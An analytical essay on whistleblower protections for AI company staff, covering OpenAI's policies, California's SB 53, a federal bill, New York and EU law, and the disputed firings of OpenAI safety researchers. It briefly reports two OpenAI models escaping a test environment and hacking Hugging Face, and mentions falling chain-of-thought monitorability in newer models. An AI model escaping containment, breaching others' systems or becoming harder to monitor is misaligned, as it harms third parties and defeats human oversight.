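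xAI is far behind. In a late-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, it said its policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations, so an employee worried about a dangerous but legal model would have no clear protection. Meta has improved most on paper, but it is also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, who faces fines of $50,000 for each breach if she promotes her memoir or disparages the company. A reasonable policy score is little comfort to a Meta employee who has watched that happen.

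AIWI has campaigned for all these companies to publish their policies, with the support of more than 35 signatories. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The ratings in *AI Companies*, AIWI's open call, still list only OpenAI as having a public policy and do not yet include Anthropic's.

### Whether the scandal caused the changes

OpenAI opened the Integrity Line before Vox published anything, so the scandal cannot have caused it. Staff were already unhappy that April, when Kokotajlo resigned and, according to Kwon, OpenAI's team noticed the equity clause. Internal pressure may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

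The case that pressure changed OpenAI's conduct is much stronger for the publication of its whistleblower policy in October 2024. By then OpenAI had faced the Vox articles, the Right to Warn letter, the complaint to the SEC and Senator Grassley's questions, all within five months. Transformer and AIWI both connect the publication to the dispute over OpenAI's agreements. OpenAI had already referred to a whistleblower policy when it answered the SEC complaint in July, so the pressure may have persuaded it to publish and revise a policy more than to create one.

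The 2026 rewrite probably had more to do with the law. OpenAI issued it eleven days after SB 53 took effect, and the new policy links to the law's text. Anthropic had also just published its own policy, and The Information presented OpenAI's revision as going further than Anthropic's. Several of the changes match AIWI's criticism, but OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when it received the findings.

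Other companies' behaviour also suggests that scandal is only part of the explanation. Meta has had several damaging whistleblower cases and still keeps its policy private. Koch welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish its policy without a scandal forcing it to, although Anthropic had faced a smaller embarrassment over its own secret non-disparagement clauses. Meta is now writing a procedure for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a phrase that nearly matches the wording of SB 53. The events of 2024 best explain why OpenAI published before its rivals, but companies now seem to be adding procedures for catastrophic risks mainly because of the law.

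### The figures that would show whether it works

None of the nine companies in the Institute's index got any points for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works. Companies elsewhere commonly publish whistleblowing statistics. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens do so every year, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some.

The limited evidence about AI staff is discouraging. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at several companies and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI also counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders took AI safety concerns to journalists anonymously. People who trusted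 internal channels would have less reason to contact a reporter, though some of these insiders may have tried those channels first. None of these findings is specific to OpenAI.

AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports they receive and resolve, the share that are anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and the proportion of people who report and later leave. A high number of reports would not necessarily be bad news, since a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute also suggests an anonymous staff survey, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

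The most useful figures OpenAI could publish would show what happens to safety concerns at each step in its policy: how many Compliance received, how long each review took, how many Compliance closed without passing them on, how many reached the Safety and Security Committee, and how many changed a decision. Annual totals would not reveal anything about OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also report how many of the people who raised concerns under their own names were still at the company a year later, compared with colleagues on the same teams. A difference would not prove retaliation, because people who raise concerns may be unhappier and more likely to leave anyway, but a large one would give the board a good reason to investigate.

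## Whether the law now protects someone who warns of a danger

If OpenAI punished an employee for raising a concern, the employee would probably have to rely on a statute, because the company's promise not to retaliate lacks the wording that would let staff enforce it. In 2024, neither federal nor California law clearly protected an OpenAI employee who warned of a danger that broke no law. California now protects some of these warnings, but a broader federal bill has not passed. No American whistleblower law clearly protects an AI company employee who gives confidential evidence to a reporter.

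### What the law covered in 2024

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, already applied to OpenAI. It forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. The report can go to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out two gaps in section 1102.5. The section leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing, and it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

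Federal law was patchier. Sayidali and colleagues explain that there is no single federal whistleblower law, and that most protections for private-sector workers are tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. The best known, in the Dodd-Frank Act, concern securities law. They offer double back pay and a direct route to federal court, but the Supreme Court narrowed them in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018).

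Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. The SEC's rule treated people who reported internally as whistleblowers, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers therefore could not use the Act's protection against retaliation, however strong his evidence.

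An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities, and OpenAI had none in 2024. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank was written for safety warnings. If a researcher found that a model could help design a pathogen, Dodd-Frank would protect them only if the company had also broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about the danger, and only after they had told the SEC.

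### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, which would have closed part of the gap. The bill would have protected people who told the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, including its whistleblower provisions, on 29 September (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024, *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*). His veto message, quoted in an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), nonetheless said that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public.

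Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts let any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer qualify as a whistleblower. The state Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. The Assembly amended it heavily on 2 and 5 September, and the final text protected people who warned of catastrophic risk only if they were employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to Plural's record of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly passed the new version a week later by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted it the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

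It is not publicly known who asked for the narrower definition. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved. It acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The Senate Rules Committee withheld communications with Wiener's office but released letters that opponents had sent to other committees, objecting strongly to the early whistleblower provisions.

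Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. AI companies had warned that insiders might reveal proprietary information, and Gandhi thought that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly. This is a better argument against frivolous complaints than against leaks, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to the public. It also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. A contractor who told the attorney general about a failed test would reveal no more than an employee who did the same.

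The same round of bargaining also cut the bill's maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removed a reference to outside audits of companies' safety plans.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, during the law's first weeks in force, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. More companies have probably crossed the thresholds since.

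The law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, because section 1102.5 covers violations of any law. Only a "covered employee" is also protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks that most staff whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but the limits are unclear. On a broad reading, the term includes anyone who works on information security, since one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) that causes loss of property. On a narrow reading, it includes only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

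A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger stems from a catastrophic risk. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

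- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal government activity does not count, nor does information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

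A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate the problem. Staff can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI warns that "federal authority" might not include members of Congress, although OpenAI's policy allows reports to them. The list of recipients leaves out the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports of safety incidents.

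Large developers must run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report each month on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but not share a report with any officer or director accused in it. This requirement is stronger than OpenAI's published procedure, which lets Compliance decide which safety concerns reach the board.

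LawAI noticed that SB 53 lets an employee use the channel with only a good-faith belief, but bans retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause. Someone who honestly reported a weak suspicion would have used the channel properly, yet could still have no claim under SB 53 if a manager identified them and retaliated. The law does not forbid the company to try to identify the writer, and guessing is easier because only covered employees can use the channel.

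### What an employee could win in court

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than under ordinary rules. Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator two weeks after a report to the attorney general. The evaluator must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway for independent and legitimate reasons.

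That second step could decide many cases. If the evaluator had also sent internal documents to a journalist, the company could still argue under SB 53 that it would have dismissed anyone who did that. It would need strong evidence, such as earlier dismissals for similar leaks.

The evaluator could also ask a judge for an early order against the company, which might restore the job while the case continued. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, which is a low standard. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. This may be the most useful remedy in the law, because someone who wins after three years has been out of a fast-moving field for all that time.

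If the evaluator wins, the court can make the company pay reasonable legal fees. The state's own penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue. Any real deterrent would have to come from the employee's lawsuit and the publicity around it.

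SB 53 also addresses part of the 2024 scandal over exit agreements by barring frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. Threatening a current employee's vested equity over a report to the attorney general would very probably count as retaliation, even though the law does not mention clawbacks by name. The Public Press had objected that it "says nothing about the equity clawbacks" that Saunders described to senators. The protection is less certain for former employees, whom SB 53 does not mention, and it would not cover a threat over public criticism.

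### The critics of SB 53

SB 53 protects reports made before harm occurs, as Wiener said in response to criticism of the law. Covered employees may report a danger arising from a foreseeable risk if they have reasonable cause to believe in it, and they don't need proof. The Public Press concluded that the law protects people only after harm has occurred, apart from those who accurately predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball". I think this misreads the law. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly involves harm that has already happened, but it determines which jobs make someone a covered employee, not what they may report.

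Rosenberg still had a point about the threshold. An evaluator may know that a model's safeguards fail one time in five but not whether the failures would cause 5 deaths or 500. LawAI observes that the wording implies a risk of 49 deaths isn't serious enough to report, whereas New York protects warnings of significant harm to even one person. A danger to hundreds of people might not count either if the harm were spread across separate incidents. Lawyers can argue that "reasonable cause" leaves room for uncertainty about the number of deaths, but a worried employee would be relying on an argument that no court has accepted yet.

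The exclusion of attacks directed by humans is just as serious. On LawAI's reading, the cyberattack in Bullock and Arnold's example would fall outside the definition if a human criminal directed it, however much damage it did. An employee could still report the company for lying about whether it had followed its published safety framework, but the danger alone would not be enough to protect a report.

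The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, found it "concerning" that the final text covers so few people. Luskin (2025) gave the law more credit in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcoming the secure internal channel and the duty to tell staff their rights. Companies can meet that duty by posting a notice in the workplace or giving staff a written one each year. The duty may matter more than it seems, since many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not understand their employer's reporting system.

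LawAI's most favourable point is that employees can report breaches of the law's transparency rules. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. An engineer who has no protection for warning that a model is dangerous may therefore be protected for reporting that the developer's published report is false.

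Saunders had asked the Senate for a clear point of contact in government. SB 53 provides somewhere to send a warning, but whoever receives it may not have the expertise to judge it or the power to stop a launch. The attorney general can seek penalties if the company has broken the law, but LawAI finds no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no violation, and no federal authority with established responsibility for such risks.

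### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Two of its models had escaped a test environment in late July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger the state's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

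OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin does not describe any request to widen the whistleblower provisions. But staff could have reported breaches of the new monitoring duty, so the change could have helped ordinary engineers whom the covered-employee clause leaves out.

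OpenAI published its request ten days before the legislative session ended. No resulting change to SB 53 had been reported by early December.

### The federal bill

Senator Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office justified the bill partly by citing the "chilling effect" of AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's agreements were the best-known example, so the scandal over them clearly helped make the case for the bill.

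The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size, whether or not their work involves safety. One of the two kinds of problem they could report is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. Saunders's testimony that hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls would fit this definition closely, but it might not meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold.

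The other is an "AI violation", which means a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Under the second part, the violation is the company's poor response, so the bill is slightly narrower than supporters suggest when they describe it, as they often do, as protecting anyone who reports such a danger. If a researcher reported a danger that the company was already fixing, the company's lawyer could argue that there had been no violation. However, the researcher would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, even if that belief turned out to be wrong.

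Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill's standard much better suited to AI than California's, because federal law has used similar wording for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. SB 53 would help only if the employee was covered and had reason to expect enormous damage. Under the federal bill, the employee would mainly have to show that they reasonably believed the danger was real and specific and that OpenAI was not dealing with it properly.

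Someone who suffered retaliation would go through these steps:

1. They would file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, under the procedures of the federal whistleblower law for aviation workers. That law allows only 90 days to file, and the same limit would probably apply here.
2. The department would use a burden of proof similar to California's. The worker must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove clearly that it would have acted the same way without it.
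3. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury decide.
4. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

For a researcher with a $400,000 salary who was out of work for a year, double back pay would be $800,000 before interest. That is more than California's fine, although at a company like OpenAI a researcher's equity may be worth more than the salary. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could stop a company from excluding former employees from a tender offer because they reported to Congress.

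Under the bill, no contract, company policy or agreement to go to arbitration before using the bill's procedures could take away or limit these rights. OpenAI's 2024 General Release made departing employees give up whistleblowing and retaliation claims and take disputes to private arbitration. Had the bill been law, neither term could have blocked a claim for retaliation over a protected report. The company could still have asked them to promise not to criticise it in the press, because the bill protects disclosures only to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company.

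The bill is not law as of December 2026. It is with the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, and 22 organisations have written to the chair, Bill Cassidy, to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is not publicly clear whether the final defence bill will include the amendment.

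### Rival bills and the threat to state law

A federal law could also weaken California's protections. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the block could apply to the three state laws on frontier developers.

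The draft included its own whistleblower protections. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the draft would turn the leading state rules against retaliation into national standards. AI workers in states without such rules would gain from this. Californians would gain less and would lose the chance of a stronger state law while the ban lasted. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws.

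By December, three newer proposals, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, had taken a different approach. They would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan, one of the two politicians behind the three-year ban, has dropped the ban in the revised bill, FRONTIER. None of the three proposals has passed.

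In December 2025 President Trump also put pressure on states by ordering the attorney general to sue to overturn their AI regulations and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If California lost the law's transparency duties as well as its whistleblower clauses, ordinary engineers would also be worse off, because much of what they can now report is breaches of those duties.

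### New York and the European Union

New York enacted its own law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The Public Press reported that the state chose to rely on its existing whistleblower statute, which protects workers who report any activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The activity need not be illegal, and the danger need not be catastrophic. The statute also protects former employees and many independent contractors. Workers must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for imminent danger or the likely destruction of evidence.

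The best existing American protection for an AI worker who gives a safety warning is a general law that New York broadened before the OpenAI departures. It protects people employed in New York, so most of OpenAI's staff, who work in California, could not expect to use it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, former employees, self-employed contractors and people who work for a contractor or supplier. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which could matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. If a worker shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must justify its actions.

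The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. For more than eight months afterward, people who used it to report a breach of the AI Act could count on the directive's protection only if the breach also fell under another EU law that the directive covered.

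The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, under conditions that OpenAI repeats in its policy for European staff. An employee in San Francisco with a California contract could use the AI Office's reporting tool, but would gain no clear protection from dismissal by doing so.

### Three people and one missing test result

Suppose tests show that a new model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. A large AI company in California launches it anyway and leaves the result out of its published report. A safety evaluator, a product engineer and an independent contractor all find out.

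The evaluator is in the best position because, as a covered employee, they can report the danger, the misleading report or both, to the attorney general or inside the company, and can use the anonymous channel. They would not have to decide first whether the omission was illegal.

The product engineer probably isn't a covered employee and so should report a violation, not a danger. The company had to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, so the engineer has good reason to think it broke the law. The company might reply that it removed the result to protect public safety, which SB 53 allows, but it should normally have described what it removed and why. If the report didn't do this, the engineer's belief would look reasonable. It is unclear whether the company would have to let the engineer use its anonymous channel.

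California law gives a contractor who warns of a danger almost no protection. A contractor who had worked full time for the company for years might persuade a court that they were an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that. According to LawAI, SB 53 doesn't protect outside testing firms either, so an AI company could stop hiring a firm after one of its workers gives a warning.

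| Law | Safety evaluator | Product engineer | Contractor | If they go to the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Could report a violation of law, but no law yet required the company to publish the result | Same | No protection | No protection |
| California, with SB 53 | Can report the danger or the violation | Can report the violation | No protection | No protection |
| New York, for people who work there | Can report the danger | Can report the danger | Can usually report the danger | No protection |
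| Federal bill, not in force | Could report the failure to deal with the danger | Same | Same | No protection |
| EU, for people who work there | Can report a breach of the AI Act | Same | Same | Protected as a last resort |

Under EU law, the answer depends on what the company told the authorities. The AI Act does not generally require companies to publish such results, so a company might not breach it by leaving one out of a public report. It could breach the Act by failing to assess the risk properly or by hiding the result from the AI Office.

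In the United States, if the evaluator reported to the attorney general and later went to the press, the law would still protect the earlier report. The company could not lawfully dismiss the evaluator for that report, but it could try to prove that it acted only because of the leak. Federal labour law protects some public complaints about working conditions, but probably not the disclosure of a model's test result. The evaluator would do best to report to the attorney general, keep a record of the report and give reporters no confidential documents. That might get the problem investigated, but the public would not learn about the missing result unless the state acted.

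### What a first case or official report would settle

No court is publicly known to have ruled on a retaliation claim under SB 53, and California has not published an account of any warnings it has received. Because the law keeps covered employees' reports out of public records, outsiders can't tell whether staff have made any.

The first official figures are due soon. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals for the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Even one or two reports would show that someone trusted the process enough to try it. Zero would be harder to interpret, since staff might have had nothing serious to report, feared being identified, or not known that they were covered. The totals will leave out concerns that people raised only inside their companies, and need not count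 violations reported by engineers who are not covered employees.

In a court case, a judge would have to decide how far "covered employee" extends beyond the safety team, and how much evidence of a possible catastrophe counts as reasonable cause. An early order returning someone to work would probably reassure other staff more than any annual report, because it would show that a court can act before the employee has moved on to another job. A ruling that an employee had guessed wrongly about the 50-person threshold, and so had no protection under SB 53, would have the opposite effect.

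## Whether safety staff can raise concerns without losing their jobs

OpenAI employees do not usually lose their jobs for speaking up about safety. Hundreds of them signed a public letter in July 2026 asking for a way to slow AI development, and nobody has reported that the company punished them for it. But since April 2024 OpenAI has fired at least five people who worked on safety and had raised concerns or dealt closely with outside experts. The company said each firing was for another reason, and no court or outside investigator has publicly settled who was right.

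### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Sutskever. In April 2024 OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation. Neither Silicon UK nor Woo and Palazzolo could find out what the two were accused of leaking.

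Aschenbrenner says that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing a memo about OpenAI's security with the board, and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis. He says it then told him that the memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning". Mowshowitz concluded that, if all this is true, OpenAI retaliated against a whistleblower.

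As for the leak, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Both sides therefore agree that Aschenbrenner wrote the memo and gave something to outsiders. Izmailov's dismissal suggests that the leak inquiry was more than an excuse, because nobody has connected him with the memo. But a real leak is consistent with Aschenbrenner's account, in which the document gave OpenAI grounds to discipline him and the memo turned a warning into a dismissal. His claim about the memo's role depends on what someone told him in a private conversation, and there is no known recording or second witness.

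### Ryan Beiermeister and adult mode

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in early January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", the radio station KFGO reported.

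The only public evidence that her objections led to her dismissal is that they came first. This is weak evidence because a safety executive's job includes objecting to product plans, so almost any dismissal would follow some objection. OpenAI also had to take a discrimination complaint seriously, and the law protects people who make such complaints from retaliation too. But an accusation like this one is hard to check from outside, and it damages the credibility of anyone who might later want to criticise the company. Nobody has published a finding on the complaint, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's reason was genuine.

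### The October 2026 dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident for six days, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

Korbak and Balesni also worked on monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they act, and monitorability is how well people can catch dangerous plans by reading it. Korbak had been looking for the cause of its decline in OpenAI's newest models, called Astra, and Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to preserving it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He also coined the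 term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up.

In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In the letter and in posts on X, they described what the company had told them.

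| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared intellectual property. He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed |
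| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting. She had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI has given only general reasons for firing the three safety researchers. It first said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Huo they had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. On 9 October it announced that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Welborn, 2026, *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*).

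OpenAI also released an internal memo in which a research leader, whom it did not name, praised the three researchers' work and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. When TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Companies rarely publish their evidence against someone they have fired, because of privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. OpenAI would also have had to describe the information it was trying to protect. But these reasons do not explain why OpenAI gave Korbak nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three privately with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

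### Whether they shared information outside the rules

Korbak and Balesni deny going beyond their jobs, but not that they communicated closely with outsiders. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they wrote with Wang, says that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies of the time and that the three do not "believe" they exceeded their mandates at any point. Someone who had broken a rule by accident could honestly use the same careful wording.

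They are much firmer about a leak to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique behind the Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. The three write that they were not the source and do not know who was. They add that the article damaged their efforts to agree limits with other companies, which would have given them a good reason not to leak the technique. They also mention a rumour that they shared a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. If the memo is part of the further "breach of trust", OpenAI fired them without hearing their answer to one of its most serious charges.

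Wang's case is different because she says she was told she was dismissed for reading information, not sharing it. Dismissal looks harsh if she opened one email by mistake and reported it, but not if she opened many. OpenAI has not released the email logs that would show which happened. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but did not report which of the three had handled it.

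Each of the three researchers could plausibly have broken some rule, since OpenAI says it investigated and each researcher describes conduct that a strict manager might object to. But OpenAI has not shown that any of them did.

### Whether the rules were clear

OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers reply that the Hugging Face investigation was "without precedent" and that the company was still developing its policies during the work. Both could be true. OpenAI clearly forbids staff to give confidential information to outsiders without permission, but Korbak's job was to help outsiders examine confidential records, so he could not tell from the general ban what he was allowed to share. He needed a rule on what METR could see and who could approve exceptions, and OpenAI has not published one from that period.

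The company memo's author "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which include setting out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the existing rules were clear, though the author may only have meant to endorse the letter's broader aims. In November, OpenAI adopted protocols for outside assessors that cover their discussions with employees, which also suggests that it saw a need for more detailed rules.

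Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives and checked in with his managers. If they approved what he shared, it would be unfair to blame him alone. But they could have known about the project without approving every document shared outside the company, and OpenAI has not said what his managers knew.

Wang's defence is that IT left her with access she had asked to lose. Arguing that the rules were unclear would be a poor defence, because everyone knows not to read an executive's private email.

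### Whether safety advocacy was the motive

Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The timing gives this some support, since all three had posted on X in September, either calling for AI companies to slow down or drawing attention to safety problems. OpenAI was facing criticism for disclosing its agents' break-ins too slowly and for giving METR too little time and access, so it had a motive to control what its staff told outsiders.

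The size of the July appeal is evidence against this explanation. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed it, so if calling for a slowdown were enough to get someone fired, there should have been many more dismissals. OpenAI could still have singled out a few prominent critics, but something must then have set them apart from the others. One possible distinction is that the two who worked on the Hugging Face case had unusually close contact with outside investigators.

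The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found, were among the outside assessors it brought in that November. This makes it less likely that the company fired the three to shut evaluators out, although the publicity over the dismissals may have made the plan harder to abandon.

Koch and his co-authors accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly sharing it. The promise and the firings are less contradictory than this suggests, because a company can give evaluators access on agreed terms and still not let individual employees decide what to share.

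OpenAI may have objected to how freely the researchers talked to people outside the company, rather than to their opinions or to one serious leak. Balesni's account of his exit call fits this explanation best. If so, the dismissals were not punishment for advocacy, but that would hardly reassure the researchers' former colleagues, who also need outside experts to do their work. As long as OpenAI keeps the reasons secret, a cautious employee cannot tell which conversations are safe and may avoid all of them. Wang told those who remained that they "could be next, without being told why".

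### Sharing with an outside safety group

OpenAI was probably not firing whistleblowers in the legal sense, though Representative Greg Casar said it appeared to be firing them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI explained that California protects people who take information to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who take it to a private organisation or the press. He knew of no law that would protect sharing information with an outside safety group, and thought there probably should not be one (Nolan). He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

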